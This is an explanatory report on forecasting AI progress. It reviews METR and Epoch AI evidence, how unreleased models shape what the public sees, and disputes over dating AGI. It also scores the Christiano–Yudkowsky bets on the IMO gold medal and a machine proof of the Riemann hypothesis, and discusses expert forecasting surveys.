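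Work that depends on judgment may be different, because nobody has shown the same steady progress there. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index.

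Developers can train a model on thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check, but they have no quick way to check whether a research direction was a good choice. Progress in judgment could therefore be slow. It could also be fast but go unnoticed, since a hopeless model and one that is nearly good enough could both be rated "none useful". Asking staff to rank the models' designs against human ones, including bad human ones, would show whether newer models were improving.

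### What the public doesn't see

Companies often have a model for months before they release it. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. It judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. On September 23, Fable 5.1 had been public for three weeks, so customers were still starting to use it when Anthropic already had its successor.

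If a company tests a new version every two months and releases every third one, the public will see steps three times as large as its staff do. Releases from rival companies partly fill the gaps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 and Fable 5 12 days later, and Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The highest score from any company rose by just 0.8 points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was already almost as good as Fable 5. The smooth public trend therefore depends on several companies staying close in capability and continuing to release their best models. If one company had a long lead and a reason to keep its models secret, the public could see a sudden jump even if the technology had improved gradually.

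An unreleased model may also have effects that outsiders can see. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and gave partners access before the public. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. In both cases, people outside the company learned about the system before they could use it, but only because the company chose to tell them.

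Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the steps between internal models could stay the same size but come twice as often. Outsiders who see only a few releases would struggle to tell this from bigger steps.

### Putting a date on AGI

Some people think AGI has arrived, or nearly has. Li reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested Astra might be the start of the "AGI era". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". By other standards, AGI hasn't arrived. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, and EconoTimes points out that Astra's scores don't show whether it meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on economically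 valuable work.

*The Fabled Fable 5* argues that the trends will probably continue but that nobody can tell where along them AGI falls. For example, Fable 5 was about half a point above Epoch AI's trend line, but that doesn't show how many points remain before AGI.

The difficulty of dating AGI's arrival is some evidence that it has gradual predecessors. If AGI had appeared in one leap from much weaker systems, lenient and strict definitions would give about the same date. But the earliest claims that AGI had arrived were about GPT-4 in 2023, and stricter tests were still unmet in November 2026. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the record score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 40 points, and more than 15 systems held the record. At least some people's thresholds for AGI must therefore be far apart in capability.

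However, people can disagree about the date of AGI because they define it differently. Someone who thinks AGI requires consciousness or a body would deny that any language model qualifies, however suddenly it had appeared. Disagreement today is also weak evidence about whether the last step to AGI will be gradual. If current systems lack long-term memory or judgment, and one new method supplies it, the same model could meet several strict definitions.

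Forecasters could test for a chain of slightly less general systems by setting thresholds in advance, such as 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, and recording when a model first reaches each one. If each new record added three percentage points, getting from GPT-5's 57% to 100% would take about 14 models. In a jump, one model would pass several thresholds at once.

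## Forecasts and bets that have come due

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had also tried to set a test in advance, by looking for an event before AGI that one of them expected and the other didn't. They found this surprisingly hard, because each thought his own view described the ordinary world. Yudkowsky feared that whatever trend he pointed to, Christiano would predict that it would continue. Cotra suggested picking a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked this in principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. He also expected individual benchmarks to stay on trend, because developers aim at them.

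They ended up with one bet and several looser statements.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 8% | At least 16% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world output is growing 7% a year | About 33% | 40% to 65% for a proof before AI ends the world | Yes, in November 2026 |
| A clever idea is worth more than four times the compute | Very surprising within a few years | Expected more large gains | Probably yes, with reasoning models |
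| People invest over $50 billion in one model | Fits his view | Would slightly favour Christiano | Depends on what counts |

### The Olympiad bet

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems. The AI had to be built before the contest and win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge for AI developers. Christiano first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. So both thought it probably wouldn't happen. The forecasting site Metaculus also gave about 8%, and its median date for an AI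 winning gold was 2039.

Some of the bet's terms were unclear. Christiano clarified on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market about the same event, that the bet required success by the summer 2025 contest, though Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of that year. The Grand Challenge also asked for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, but a Manifold user reported that Christiano would concede whichever language the AI used. The language mattered because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025 with proofs in ordinary English. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

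Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and here he seems to have been right. Both companies' systems solved five problems in 2025 and missed the sixth. An earlier Google DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but under Christiano's rule, the third problem counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, as happened that year. The system failed to solve the third.

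Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted their forecasts equally should now give Yudkowsky's two-thirds of the weight. If AI had failed, they would have moved only slightly towards Christiano, because his 92% probability of failure was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. One commenter suggested updating by a factor of 1.05 instead of two, because neither man had spent long on the question.

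Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI transforms the world very abruptly, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a medal would suggest AI progress depends more on effort and engineering than on gradual scaling. But he said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because people had invested little in theorem proving.

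The result has even less bearing on whether AGI will have predecessors. Google DeepMind's 2024 system performed at silver-medal level, though it took up to three days on some problems. Christiano had given about a 20% chance to a bronze or silver, and had said in advance that he wouldn't count either as a point for Yudkowsky. AI won gold sooner than he expected, but a slightly weaker system came first.

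### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky liked the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as a test because a proof would be impressive but earn almost nothing. As he understood Christiano, AGI comes at the end of an economic process in which useful systems attract the investment that pays for better ones, and a proof has no particular place in that process. Yudkowsky thought a proof could come well before AI had much effect on the economy. He asked whether Christiano would agree that a machine proof before rapid economic growth seemed to fit Yudkowsky's view better.

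Christiano gave a probability of about one third that an automated proof would come before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave 65% to a proof coming before AI ended the world if that was a long way off, and 40% if it was about five years away, since people might not get round to the problem in time. In their next conversation, Christiano said a proof wouldn't be that surprising, because he was unsure how hard formal mathematics was for AI compared with more useful work, and he expected 7% growth to come fairly late.

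On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year, less than half of Christiano's threshold, so the proof came before growth reached that threshold.

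It is less clear that the proof was automated. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, where he says that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Even if the proof counts as automated, the outcome favours Yudkowsky only a little, because it was between 1.2 and 2 times as likely under his figures as under Christiano's.

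The months before the proof are more informative about predecessors. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function after being asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

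Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the larger steps. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, like the Riemann hypothesis. In October, it released 706 significant results at once. The public could therefore watch AI get better at mathematics for six months before the proof.

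Weaker systems had come first, but most people did not take them as a warning, and very few predicted the date. The Metaculus forecast was still about 2035 just before the announcement, although Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there update slowly. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

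In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that methods still separated from AGI by "great algorithmic gaps" might prove the hypothesis. He now draws a stronger conclusion from the proof, arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including AI research. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium that is not yet weapons-grade, by a process that might soon make it so.

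Williams also thinks that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI became superhuman at research before it could act autonomously across the real world, and considers this order lucky for safety. If they are right, a system well short of AGI can already do some of the hardest work in science. That leaves less room for the leap Bensinger expected, at least in mathematics.

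Byrnes's example of a valuable idea that everyone had missed was a possible simple proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, but says it contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. It looks more like a combination of many existing ideas than one overlooked trick.

### Clever ideas and large budgets

Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. He meant one that took little work to find compared with the work people had already put into the problem. He wanted to compare it with the best rival methods of the time, on a task that many people cared about.

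He knew that transformers had exceeded this limit. By his reading of the original paper, the improvement was equivalent to using about 100 times as much compute for translating English into German, and about 10 times as much for English into French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's, and thought AGI would need at least one more big insight and perhaps as many as four.

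Christiano's forecast looks wrong about reasoning training, which brought an estimated tenfold gain. He could reply that the estimate doesn't compare rival methods on one established task, or that the work behind reasoning models wasn't small. He had also said that a big private project might put in, say, 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so outsiders would see a jump while insiders had been getting data all along. These replies have some force, but a tenfold gain is well over his limit, and Yudkowsky's expectation of more large gains has held up better.

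This prediction is the most relevant of the four to whether AGI will have close predecessors, because an idea that improves a system as much as a large increase in compute could let a developer skip several steps. But to cross Davidson's estimated gap in one step, an idea would have to improve a system as much as using thousands of times more compute.

Yudkowsky also named events that would count in Christiano's favour. He said he would feel slightly more as if he were living in Christiano's world once people invested more than $50 billion in a single model, and much more so if they spent $10 trillion or if fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year. His own view allowed all of this, but he thought Christiano's predicted it more narrowly. Christiano, however, didn't expect many programmers to earn even $10 million, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on training a model until after people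 had faced the risk from misaligned AI.

The $50 billion test depends on what counts as investing in a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Shah and colleagues cite a 2.4-fold annual growth in training costs for earlier years. If costs kept growing at that rate after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a leading training run would cost about $2.5 billion in late 2026 and pass $50 billion around 2030. Technology companies already spend far more than $50 billion on data centres, but they use those centres for many models and millions of customers.

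Large budgets are consistent with each useful system attracting the money for the next, but they could also arise without a profitable system along the way. Yudkowsky imagined Jeff Bezos putting $50 billion into a new system because its predecessor had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Christiano also listed signs that would count against his own view, including AI that could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it stayed small. AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a week, but investment is enormous, so this sign hasn't appeared.

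### Why both views fit the same trends

Most of these tests measure how quickly AI improves or how soon it affects the economy. Economic growth wouldn't show whether AGI had close predecessors, because it also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI. Growth could stay at 3% through a long series of steadily better systems if adoption is slow, or rise above 7% after one sudden invention if adoption is fast.

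Christiano's main forecast, that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one, has the same weakness. It also can't come due until growth takes off. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus gave it a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate. In the comments on the Olympiad bet, Christiano also gave a 25% chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky thought rapid growth before the end of the world was less likely than Christiano did. Neither of Christiano's forecasts can help settle the question soon.

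According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to last only "until we suddenly die", so the two views predict the same world up to that point. Astral Codex Ten also imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about its progress on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both point to this AI as an example of what they expect, since its IQ grows at a steady rate but its effect on society is sudden.

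Christiano and Yudkowsky had a real case like this in Go. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By Google DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above a leading program from 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. After allowing for extra hardware and a likely bias in the ratings, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed this to how little effort people had previously put into Go. Yudkowsky took it as an example of how AI progress goes.

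A reader of the debate objected that Christiano's explanation depends on how one defines a field. Computer Go had few researchers, although AI as a whole had many. After a sudden jump to AGI, a gradualist could say that the technique behind it had been an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano avoided this problem with the Olympiad by saying before the result that theorem proving had received little investment.

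For AGI, Christiano replied that when a new method appears in an important field, people usually notice it and invest heavily well before it overtakes the old one. It would count against this version of his claim if a little-known method overtook the best language models before attracting much money, because he couldn't blame a lack of interest in AI.

### What surveys add

Few surveys directly cover AGI's predecessors. Astral Codex Ten describes a small one by Rafael Harth, who asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). The median moved from 5 to 7, which suggests that Yudkowsky argued well, or at least that his argument appealed to the respondents.

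In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 took part in 2023. One question presented the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research and development, would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, a majority of those asked gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question covers what happens once AI does the research, so someone could agree with the argument and still expect a long series of weaker systems first, as Christiano does.

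In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely automated AI research was to cause rapid acceleration. They gave a probability of acceleration for each of several hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. This design is better than asking a general question about the future because it ties opinions to something people can later measure. But the samples are too small to represent either group.

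The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Readers objected that it had actually asked what share of panelists would eventually say each scenario was closest to reality. The institute then corrected its wording, according to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

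An expert who was sure that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The panelists also had to pick one of the three scenarios, even if none fit.

The panel expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026, less than a year after publication. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on the same panel, notes that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

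Subject expertise doesn't seem to have helped forecasters much. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions, including some about AI, climate change and pandemics. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

This record is a reason to expect AI to progress faster than the typical forecaster predicts. It is much weaker evidence for a sudden jump, because even a smooth trend can repeatedly surprise people who underestimate its slope. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz reports that in the week of the Riemann proof, the chance prediction markets gave to someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. He thought this was an overreaction, although 5% had been too low.
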